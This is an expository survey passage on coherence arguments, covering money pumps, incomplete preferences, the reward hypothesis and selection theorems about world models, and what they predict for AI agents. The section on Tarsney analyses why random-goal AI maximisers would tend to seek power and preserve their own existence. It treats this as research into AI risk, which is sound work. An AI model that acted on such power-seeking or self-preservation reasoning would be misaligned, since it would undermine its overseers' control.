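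Somebody offers to swap her A+ for B. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. Then they offer to swap B for A, and she may accept that too. She ends up with A, without the breakfast and with nothing gained in return. But her preferences don't force her to make either swap, whereas the traveller with circular preferences acts on a strict preference at every step.

Thornley suggests that Anna can protect herself by following a rule never to take an option worse than one she has already turned down. When she accepts the visit to her sister, she turns down A+. The second swap would give her A, which is worse than A+, so under this rule she refuses it.

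Following the rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose it did. She would have turned down X and would now face a choice between Y and Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, so she would not have turned X down. The same reasoning works for longer series of offers.

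However, the rule requires Anna to remember what she has turned down. Two people with the same booking, preferences and offer may choose differently because of what each refused last month. This conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still ahead should matter.

The rule can also fail when something unexpected happens. Suppose Anna's sister falls ill, and Anna has to choose between the seaside week without breakfast (A) and a week at home, which she likes even less. Both are worse than the booking she gave up (A+), so the rule forbids both. It needs an exception for surprises, but then she can end up with A after giving up A+. Thornley would attribute such a loss to what she didn't know, not to her preferences.

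Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume completeness. Suppose the traveller violates transitivity by preferring Berkeley to San Jose and San Jose to San Francisco, but having no preference between Berkeley and San Francisco. If she is indifferent between those two, an extra cent makes her prefer San Francisco to Berkeley. The cent is too little to change her preference for San Jose over San Francisco, so her preferences become circular and the driver can exploit them. If she instead has a gap between Berkeley and San Francisco, the cent makes no difference and her preferences don't become circular.

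In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales suspects that the sure-loss argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, not how it makes decisions, but he leaves the question open.

### Committees and contracts

An agent can also avoid losses without remembering what it has refused. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines an agent that refuses to trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, even when somebody adds a small bonus, so no utility function over toppings describes it. Wentworth models the agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. The committee makes a trade only if at least one member gains and none loses.

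No series of trades can bring such a committee back to an option it gave up, because every trade raises some member's utility and lowers nobody's, so the total always rises. A committee like this can represent any transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes that has gaps. Anna's preferences, for example, need two members. From best to worst, one ranks the options A+, A, B and the other ranks them B, A+, A. This committee would keep A+, because the first member would veto the swap for B.

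Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members will often do better by making a contract that fills the gaps. Suppose Anna and Ben plan their weekends together and each has a veto. Next weekend, one of two invitations will arrive, with equal chances. A boat trip would be worth 10 to Anna and −1 to Ben, and a concert would be worth 10 to Ben and −1 to Anna. If they keep their vetoes, they will turn down either invitation and get 0. If they agree now to accept whichever one comes, each of them expects

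0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

Both will want to sign the contract. Once they have, they will together behave like a single agent that trades Anna's utility against Ben's at some fixed rate. The contract has to be binding, because one of them will want to back out when the time comes to carry it out.

Sami Petersen defended incomplete preferences in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) by developing Thornley's idea into a formal rule for choosing between whole plans. He proved that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan if it prefers another plan it could have chosen at the start. He also argued that the rule doesn't generally lead the agent to complete its preferences.

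These results conflict less than they seem to. In the weekend example, an agent that compares whole plans will also accept both invitations, because Anna and Ben both prefer that plan at the start. But if they knew that only the boat trip was on offer, Ben would prefer to refuse, and no contract would help both of them, so the gap would remain.

Even when they do sign, their choice doesn't determine a single utility function. Accepting both invitations makes sense if a unit of Ben's utility counts for anything between 0.1 and 10 units of Anna's. The pair could use one rate this weekend and another the next without following a dominated plan on either, as long as the two weekends are separate problems.

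So an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences, but the contract argument gives some agents a reason to complete their preferences anyway. The reason is strongest for an agent that faces many uncertain offers, can foresee what they might be, and can commit itself in advance.

### Will AI avoid exploitation?

Bales examines the whole argument from sure losses to predictions about AI. He objects to the premise that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility, because nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent that refuses to run any risk of some terrible outcome, however small, violates this axiom. It would pay a penny to remove the risk whether that risk was 10% or 0.01%. This may be extravagant, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets a lower risk in return. Gustafsson finds only an argument for continuity that is almost a money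 pump.

Bales thinks an AI might well have preferences like these. For example, it might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It still wouldn't necessarily pay a swindler who promised it infinite value for £100, because it might have a better use for the money and the swindler might be lying.

This objection is correct, but it only slightly weakens the idea that capable agents evaluate outcomes consistently. An agent that satisfies the other three axioms still ranks every lottery. Describing that ranking may just require several numbers for each outcome, compared in order of priority, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter, then by second.

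Bales's objections to the claim that AI will avoid exploitation matter more. He accepts that the pressure to make AI systems competent will probably make them less exploitable, but doubts it will make them immune, because immunity brings fewer benefits than it seems to. To exploit an AI's inconsistent preferences, somebody has to know about them, want to use them and have goods to trade. And anyone who can't money-pump the AI can still lie to it, threaten it or take advantage of knowing more than it does.

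Making an AI's preferences consistent enough to avoid sure losses takes effort that could have gone into improving its financial reasoning, which might protect it from more losses. Consistency also takes computation, and although an AI can reduce the amount by approximating expected utility maximisation or describing the world more coarsely, both shortcuts have drawbacks.

Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, even though companies are under strong competitive pressure. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A successful organisation can therefore have a decision procedure that allows cyclic preferences. But the example doesn't show that successful boards often switch between plans in a cycle, and Bales himself says the evidence is far from decisive.

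He also argues that an AI with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor has to lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to trade C for A, which the original AI considers worse. However, a successor with the same circular preferences would pay for each trade and end up with what it started with, which the original AI shouldn't like either if it cares about its resources.

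Bales qualifies his point about hypothetical exploitation in a footnote. Ordinary events can also make an inconsistent agent lose out, as in Grace's example of a company with three chief executives. Bales answers that such cases give a reason to remove only the inconsistencies that actually come up. That seems right, and selection can be expected to do roughly the same, since training can't penalise a loss that never happens.

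He ends with a weaker claim that he finds more plausible, which is that the threat of exploitation pushes an AI toward approximating an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often or where people could exploit it. This is close to Yudkowsky's own view that people won't be able to predict large violations of coherence.

### What a maximiser would do

Bales argues that even if an AI does maximise expected utility, we can't predict what it will do from that alone, because any behaviour counts as maximising expected utility if the outcomes are described in enough detail, as with Ben's moods. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know something about its utility function, for example that it is simple or that it resembles what current training methods produce.

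The philosopher Christian Tarsney shows that we can infer a lot from a little knowledge of an agent's goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he doubts that sure losses will turn AI systems into expected utility maximisers, but assumes that they are maximisers to see what follows. His agents care only about which of a finite number of final outcomes they reach, which is already a restriction of the kind that Bales asks for. Their goals are otherwise unknown, so Tarsney draws each agent's utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome and rules out no pattern of preferences except indifference to everything.

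He then asks whether such an agent would seek power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. If one option leaves open every lottery that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If that option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Staying alive usually gives an agent more power in this sense, since a destroyed agent can't influence anything.

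Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they don't fit this pattern. Tarsney proves that, without more information about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of options by power can predict which option the agent is more likely to choose. His example has ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and gives the other nine equal chances. The other lets the agent pick a favourite, which then has a probability of 1/4, while each of the rest has 1/12.

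| Agent's goals | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of picking a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Neither the power to avoid a bad outcome nor the power to promote a good one is simply greater than the other. An agent that is easy to please, because only one outcome is bad for it, wants the first, while an agent that is hard to please, because only one outcome is good for it, wants the second.

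Tarsney's agents also ignore their own past choices, unlike an agent that follows Thornley's rule, so Tarsney's results don't automatically apply to agents with incomplete preferences. His predictions about expected utility maximisers are most useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every such agent would find that power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or seeking it would mean sacrificing a great deal. Where many powerful agents hold each other in check, knowing that an AI maximises expected utility may be of fairly little help in predicting what it will do.

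## Whether the utility is over future states or over anything at all

Tarsney can make predictions about his agents because he assumes they care only about which final outcome they reach. Rohin Shah argues that without such an assumption, knowing that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict what it will do. The axioms require an agent to rank outcomes consistently, but they don't specify what counts as an outcome.

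### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah's argument works for any policy, however pointless. Write h for the history so far and a for the next action, and define

u(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it scores less, so the policy maximises u. (If an agent could gain extra steps by departing once, u also has to be 0 at every step after the first departure.)

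Shah applies this to a robot that does nothing but twitch, and to an agent that always chooses the option labelled "A". Both maximise a utility function, but neither seems to have a goal. Such an agent could even be intelligent, in the sense that part of it predicts the world very accurately without influencing its actions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the argument to the premises that all behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the argument as technically sound, but maintains that coherence and goals are still connected in an important way.

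Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule out the twitching robot, because its outcomes can be whole histories. If nothing is uncertain, the axioms require only a complete and transitive ranking, and an observer can always construct one by ranking the actual history first.

Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI systems. He bases this on what people want and how they train their systems, and he denies that it follows from a theorem about rational choice.

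Grace agrees that any behaviour could be coherent, but she thinks Shah's argument confuses logical implication with probability. Pressure toward coherence can make twitching much less likely without making it impossible. The pressure also acts on the preferences an agent really has, not those an observer could invent for it. Suppose a creature called Alex twitches because several of its urges conflict. An observer can credit Alex with a desire for exactly this series of twitches, but Alex doesn't have that desire. If Alex can notice the conflict and change itself, it will, and its behaviour will change too.

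Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy just to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will compromise. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

Grace expects repaired preferences to stay close to the old ones, so she thinks such repairs will usually make an agent more goal-directed and will rarely leave it wanting one exact series of twitches. She concedes that an agent with no preferences has no conflict to repair. Shah replied that this was the case he had in mind. He accepts that coherence may turn weak goals into strong ones, but he doubts that intelligence alone gives a system goals. His example was the language model GPT-3, which is capable, though it is at best questionable to say that it cares about anything.

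### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, commented on Grace's essay that nobody has explained what an internal preference is. Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside an agent might count as a preference if, in many circumstances, it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. But this again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies.

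Ngo compares utility to health points in computer games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Another reader replied that such a score would still be very useful for deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it could be, and compared this to the way economists use utilities. He worries about people who reason from utilities to the design of an AI. The comparison illustrates the distinction between a description of behaviour and an evaluator, because a good score for patients needn't correspond to any organ.

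In an earlier essay, Ngo argued that preferences over world states exclude some reasonable goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The world state in any single year isn't enough to tell whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Similarly, someone who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest.

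If the preferences are over histories instead, they can explain any behaviour. The traveller who pays $150 to go round in a circle may enjoy round trips. Preferences over states can also explain any behaviour if the states are detailed enough. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because she comes home older and with memories of the trip. To call her inconsistent, an observer has to decide that these differences don't matter, and Ngo knows of no theorem that justifies that decision.

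### A theorem about final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell avoid some of these difficulties in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They use only revealed preferences, so they don't have to explain what goes on inside the agent. They also specify in advance what the agent can value.

Wentworth and Lorell use a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. In general the moves can be random, and the agent can receive a reward at each step. In their version, the current state and action fully determine the next state, and only the state at a final time T has any value.

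If every final state is equally valuable, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case. Suppose Anna can get from any of her three destinations to any other in one step, and her policy is to stay wherever she is. If this policy is optimal, the beach is worth at least as much as the forest, because she stays at the beach when she could go to the forest. The forest is also worth at least as much as the beach, by the same reasoning, so the two are equal. The same applies to every other pair, so all three places have the same value. Wentworth's earlier pizza committee, which kept whichever pizza it had, follows the same kind of policy.

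To prove the theorem in general, let V[S, t] be the highest final value that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. At the end, V[S, T] is simply the value of S. The earlier values follow by working backwards:

V[S, t] = max V[S′, t + 1],

where the maximum covers every state S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a state with the highest available V.

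Now suppose that at time t there are two states, X and Y, and that the agent can move from either one to A or to B. An optimal policy that chooses A from X implies

V[A, t + 1] ≥ V[B, t + 1].

If it also chooses B from Y, then

V[B, t + 1] ≥ V[A, t + 1],

so the two must be equal.

An agent following an optimal policy reaches a final state with value V[A, t + 1] if it starts from A, and one with value V[B, t + 1] if it starts from B. Since these values are equal, the two final states must be equally valuable. Another inconsistency may mean that one of them has the same value as a third final state. If such equalities link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only when every final state has the same value.

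If the required equalities don't link all the final states, the policy is always optimal for some set of values that aren't all equal. To find these values, we can group final states that must have equal value. Wherever the policy chooses one group when it could have reached another, we rank the chosen group higher. The rankings can't form a circle, because the groups in it would have to be equal and so would already be a single group. We can therefore number the groups from worst to best and use those numbers as the values.

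### Two doors and two prize rooms

Suppose a contestant enters a game show by the front door or the side door. From either door she can walk into Room A, which offers a car or a boat, or Room B, which offers an identical boat or a cash prize. She leaves with one prize. Her policy is to go to Room A from the front door and Room B from the side door. Whichever door she used, she would take the car in Room A and the cash in Room B.

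Suppose the car is worth 10 to her, the cash 7 and the boat 4. Working backwards gives:

- Room A: max(10, 4) = 10
- Room B: max(4, 7) = 7
- Either door: max(10, 7) = 10

From the side door she ends up with 7 when she could have had 10. Her policy is optimal only if the car and the cash are equally valuable. Both can still be better than the boat, so this one inconsistency doesn't mean all her values are equal.

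The example also shows how the theorem extends to agents that are only nearly optimal. If the contestant's policy always gets her within 1 point of the best prize available, the car and the cash can differ by at most 1 point. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their argument doesn't involve trades or swindlers. The contestant loses 3 points at the side door even though nobody tried to exploit her.

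But suppose the front door faces Room A, the side door faces Room B, and she likes to walk straight ahead. If the state includes which door and room she went through, there are eight final states instead of three. She can reach four of them only from the front door and the other four only from the side door, so she never faces the same choice at both. Her policy is optimal if "the car by the front door" and "the cash by the side door" are each worth 1 and the other six states are worth 0. She is no longer inconsistent, although she still goes through the same doors and takes the same prizes.

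### Where the theorem stops applying

Rewards before the end can also make any policy optimal if they are big enough at every step, as in Shah's construction. For example, if the contestant gets 5 points for walking straight ahead, going from the side door to the cash is worth 12 points, while crossing over to the car is worth 10.

Wentworth and Lorell think coherence restricts behaviour only at a distance from whatever the agent values directly. They compare this to electric fields. A suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. A highly inconsistent agent can still maximise a utility function, but most of that function has to concern the near future. So their theorem is most informative about agents with long-term plans.

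The theorem also doesn't constrain behaviour in a tree-shaped environment, where paths branch but never meet again. Each final state identifies the whole path that led to it, so we can set its utility to minus the number of steps on that path where the policy would have done something else. Following the policy is then optimal from every state. Language models write text in such an environment, since each new token makes the text longer and two different texts never merge. If the final states are complete texts, a model that always picks its most likely next token is therefore perfectly coherent, whatever it writes. Scoring the coherence of trained policies requires an environment where different paths can lead to the same state.

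The physical world may be a tree too, if we describe it in enough detail. According to quantum mechanics, the exact state of the universe in principle determines its past. A preference for never telling a lie could then count as a preference about the exact motions of air molecules in 2050. But nobody can observe or plan for states that detailed. In the rougher descriptions that people and machines use, different paths can lead to the same state. For instance, somebody can reach the same bank balance by saving or by fraud.

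The proof also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. If the contestant can't see which room holds the car, and each door carries a different hint, she may sensibly choose Room A from the front and Room B from the side. Her best choice depends on her beliefs, so the backward calculation over states no longer describes her problem. An observer who can attribute any beliefs to her can explain anything she does. Ngo suggests allowing only reasonable beliefs, but notes that nobody agrees on which ones are reasonable.

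The agent in the theorem also has no memory apart from the state. If the state includes a memory of earlier choices, like the one Anna's rule about refused options relies on, it records part of the agent's path, so fewer paths lead to the same state.

### Which goals a single reward can express

Reinforcement learning normally uses rewards at every step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which goals this is true of.

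They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and the reward for each new step can be the amount it adds:

reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So for any goal that satisfies the four axioms, a suitable reward exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the latest observation and action. For that, the preferences have to meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If the same experience t comes before two histories A and B, then

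u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. In other words, an earlier experience can weaken the preference between A and B, but it can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if utility builds up step by step as

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for t alone and an empty history has utility 0. If γ is always 1, the agent adds up its rewards, and if γ is always 0.9, each reward counts for 10% less than it would have one step earlier.

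Somebody who wants variety doesn't meet the fifth condition. After soup on Monday she prefers salad on Tuesday, and after salad she prefers soup. The first preference requires u(salad) > u(soup), and the second requires u(soup) > u(salad). Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal with this structure, in which an agent should take different actions in two states. Adding information to the state again solves the problem. If Tuesday's state includes what she ate on Monday, an ordinary reward can express her goal.

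Goals with constraints can violate independence, which more memory doesn't help with. Suppose a haulage firm wants as much profit as possible, provided that its average safety score isn't negative. Its reckless route has a profit of 1 and a safety score of −1, and its careful route has a profit of 0 and a safety score of 1. Using the reckless route every day breaks the safety rule, so the firm prefers to choose between the routes at random each day, with equal chances. But suppose that half of all days are icy, and the firm always uses the careful route on those. For the other days it can choose between the same two policies:

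| Policy on days without ice | Average profit | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always the reckless route | 0.5 | 0 |

Both now satisfy the safety rule, so the firm prefers the reckless route on every day without ice. Its preference has reversed because of what it does on icy days, which violates independence. The firm's goal is clear and sensible, but pursuing it doesn't maximise the expected total of any single reward.

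Bowling and colleagues' result limits what training with a single reward can select for directly. Such training is still informative, because the designers normally choose the reward before they see the behaviour, whereas Shah's construction starts with the behaviour and invents a reward to match. If we know that a system maximises a particular reward, we can rule out many policies.

What counts as a state also depends on the agent. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) points out that agents trained with deep neural networks construct their own states from experience, and that these may never have the Markov property. An agent might therefore treat one room as two places because it remembers coming in by different doors, or confuse two different rooms because it has forgotten a detail that distinguishes them.

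### What we have to assume about the objects of value

To predict behaviour from selection for coherence, we need to assume that the agent mostly values outcomes that come after its actions and doesn't care much how it reaches them. We also need to describe those outcomes roughly enough that different routes can lead to the same one.

One reply to Ngo suggests counting two histories as different outcomes only if some process that selects agents is likely to treat them differently. A haulage firm that judges drivers by their delivery times has no reason to distinguish between two who take different roads and arrive at the same hour. Hardly any training process would favour one random pattern of robot twitches over another, so the proposal rules out a utility function that values only one such pattern. However, what counts as a different outcome then depends on who is selecting and how. If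 human graders judge every step of an AI's work, the steps are part of the outcome too.

This helps explain why Yudkowsky's argument can survive Shah's objection. Training that scores an agent by later results will penalise it for going in circles, even if some utility function over histories would rank circles highly. But in that case the way people train the system makes it care about results, and coherence only affects how consistently it pursues them.

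Another suggestion is that the utility function has to be simple. Shah expects an agent that explicitly represents its utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function it represents has to be relatively simple. The function that justifies a random series of twitches usually isn't. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, there are

4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

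possible histories of 20 steps, and the function may need a separate instruction for each situation along the way.

But a utility function can be very simple without giving an agent a goal in the ordinary sense. "One point for choosing the option labelled A" is an example. Simple values can also concern both results and actions, as when someone wants to be out of debt in five years and also refuses to lie. If she is coherent, we can expect her to compare honest ways of repaying the money consistently by their results. But if we assumed that she valued only the result, we would wrongly expect her to lie if that cleared the debt sooner.

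## Proofs about what capable agents must contain

The theorems discussed so far concern choices, and a utility function can describe an agent's choices even if nothing inside the agent evaluates outcomes. Other proofs derive what an agent must contain from how well it performs. John Wentworth, who modelled incomplete preferences as committees, calls for more "selection theorems", meaning results about which internal structures do well across a broad class of environments, whether the selection comes from evolution, training or profit. The clearest results so far show that sufficiently capable agents must be able to predict their environment, but not that they must rank outcomes in one fixed order.

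### What a selection theorem has to show

*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an essay explaining Wentworth's programme, compares two robots that mop and polish floors. Robot A rates a room as cleanest with polish until it has applied some, then as cleanest without it, so it applies and removes polish forever. Robot B polishes the floor once and moves on to the next room. A designer who keeps the more reliable robots will end up with robots like B.

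But B could succeed either by scoring every state of the room or by following two rules, "polish a bare floor" and "leave a polished one alone". A designer who looks only at the floors has no reason to prefer either method. Proving that selection favours scoring requires finding tasks that simple rules can't do, or can only do less efficiently.

A proof that one structure is the best possible doesn't show that selection will find it. Suppose a driver improves her route by changing one turn at a time and keeping the changes that save time. If the fastest route differs from hers at three turns, and changing any one of them alone makes the trip slower, she won't find it. Evolution and gradient descent also work in small steps, so they can get stuck in the same way.

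The theorems about world models avoid part of this problem because they apply to every agent that performs well enough, however it came about. If training produces such an agent, it has the structure they describe, but the theorems don't establish whether training will produce one.

### Agents that cope with changes

The idea that controlling a system requires a model of it is much older than these theorems. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that some optimal regulator of a system acts as a fixed function of the system's state. People often quote this result as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but the theorem is weaker than that, because even a regulator that always does the same thing acts as a fixed function of the state.

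*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a more informative result. It considers an agent whose decision affects its utility but not the environment, as when Anna chooses a road without affecting whether the bridge is open. A tester changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a chosen value, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment. This regret must never exceed δ, whichever variables the tester changes, even if the tester picks the changes at random or hides some of the agent's observations.

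If an agent meets this condition, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. It is exact if δ is 0, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on how the environment works. The exceptions are environments with coincidences, such as two effects that cancel exactly.

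The proof looks at the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a tester wants to learn from Anna's driving how often rain shuts the bridge. He tells her that he will make it rain with probability q, and that otherwise engineers will hold the bridge open. If rain shuts the bridge with probability p, the coast road has an expected utility of

q × (1 − p) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − qp,

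because Anna values the beach at 1 and the town at 0. She values the forest at 0.75, so she should switch roads when qp = 0.25. If she switches at q = 0.5, then p = 0.5.

The tester can find out in a similar way how often the bridge shuts in dry weather. If the answer is 0.1, rain must affect the bridge. He can also leave the weather alone and find from Anna's choice of road that the bridge is shut on 30% of days. It must then rain on half of all days, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3.

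If Anna's regret can be as high as 0.05, she may switch anywhere between q = 0.4 and q = 0.6. The tester's estimate of p will then lie between about 0.42 and 0.63, instead of being exactly 0.5.

Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem explains why training would favour agents with a causal model but doesn't guarantee that training can produce one. For instance, an agent that has only watched barometers fall before storms can't tell from those observations whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm.

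### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tested agents with new goals instead of changed environments. The agents' actions do affect what happens next. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

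The tester gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. If an ideal agent would achieve a goal with probability s, this agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ) × s. The agent's policy then determines every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

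√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has a probability of 0.7, one can infer that probability to within 0.07 from an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. For an agent that does only 10% as well as possible, the same accuracy requires goals with up to 901 sub-goals. So even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it can still do 10% as well as possible on long enough goals.

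The proof treats an agent's choice between goals as a bet that reveals what the agent expects to happen. Suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.7 each day, independently of other days. A tester asks Anna to take the coast road on ten days and to choose at the start between two goals, getting across at most r times or more than r times. If r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a probability of 0.65. If r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a probability of 0.62. An ideal agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" at r = 7, which shows that the probability of the bridge being open is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With a hundred days instead of ten, the range shrinks to about 0.69 to 0.70. A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late, so its choices give a wider range.

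Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a model like this. An agent has to know which action gives it the best chance of crossing the bridge in one step, but not how high that chance is. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy can be optimal for such goals without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to manage longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random.

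In these results, "contain" means only that the information is in the agent's policy. The agent may not use it to predict anything. If the card from Anna's sister listed the right action for every goal and every situation, a tester could calculate from it how often the bridge is open, even if Anna never thought about the bridge. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that agents plan with the model, though researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks.

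### Bets, memory and moods

The 2025 theorem applies only to agents that do reasonably well on every goal in the test, see the whole state and never act at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops all three requirements. In Nayebi's test, the tester names a series of actions and a possible result, the agent bets for or against that result, and the tester then has the actions carried out. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's regret, the share of the best possible chance of success that it gives up, is low on average over many such bets.

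If a result has a probability p above one half and the agent bets against it with probability w, its regret is

w × (2p − 1) / p.

Suppose the regret is 3%. If p is 0.8, the agent can make the wrong bet at most 4% of the time. If p is 0.51, it can make the wrong bet up to 76% of the time, because it loses so little each time. An agent with low regret must therefore predict the results whose odds are far from even.

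A single bet shows only which result the agent treats as more likely. To learn the probability the agent assigns to a result, the tester can let it choose between betting on that result and playing lotteries with various known odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used a similar comparison to measure the utility of Anna's forest, but this one measures probability.

Nayebi also shows that a capable agent may need a memory. Suppose two drivers see the same stretch of road, but one passed a "bridge closed" sign earlier. The bridge is open with probability 0.8 for the driver who saw no sign and 0.2 for the one who did. An agent that can't remember whether it passed the sign must bet the same way in both cases on whether the bridge is open, or with the same probabilities if it bets at random. Its regret averages at least 37.5% across the two cases.

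By the same reasoning, an agent has to keep track of any lasting condition that reverses the right bet. Nayebi compares the internal variables that do this to emotions, since they can influence many decisions at once. These variables only distinguish one condition from another, so they don't amount to an evaluator. An animal might need to distinguish being hungry from being full because the same behaviour leads to different results in each, but the theorem doesn't require it to rank eating above sleeping.

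The structure an agent needs depends on the tests. If the tests fall into separate groups, the agent's memory has to preserve the distinctions that matter in each group. If two agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests and their memories hold nothing unnecessary, they must make the same distinctions, although they may label them differently.

No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that never affect its results. Knowing the probabilities of each action's outcomes is also not enough to work out what would have happened on a particular day if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the coast road and the hill road are each blocked on 30% of days. The same storms might block both, or the blockages might be independent. An agent that takes only one road a day can know both probabilities exactly without knowing whether the hill road would have been clear on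 a day when the coast road was blocked.

### The goal comes from outside

In all these proofs, the tester knows what the agent is trying to do. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function, and in the other two papers the tester gives the agent each goal or bet. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem recovers the world model from a policy and a goal.

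The calculation has too many unknowns if we don't know Anna's goal. Her switch at q = 0.5 means that rain shuts the bridge 50% of the time if she values the forest at 0.75, but 20% of the time if she values it at 0.9. As Levine points out, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model, so recovering both from behaviour requires further assumptions.

The tester could first measure how much Anna values the forest, by telling her the exact odds that the bridge is shut and seeing at what odds she switches. But he could use that value in the second test only if she valued the forest equally in both tests, which assumes the consistency that these proofs would need to establish.

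The regret conditions also assume some consistency. An agent that nearly always makes the best choice for a given goal is already close to maximising expected utility, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. But this consistency holds only while the goal stays the same. A good taxi driver can reach any address by a sensible route. His driving reveals a great deal about the streets but not where he would like to go, because each passenger chooses the destination. Ben could pass every one of these tests by driving wherever the tester asked, no matter how much his own ranking changed.

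A world model makes evaluation easier. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone with an accurate causal model can find a good policy for any utility function over the same variables. An observer who has extracted a world model from a general agent can also calculate how promising each state is for any goal. In this weak sense, the agent's policy contains an evaluator for every goal, including goals that conflict. But these theorems give no reason why the agent would keep to one of those goals.

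### What would produce a fixed ranking

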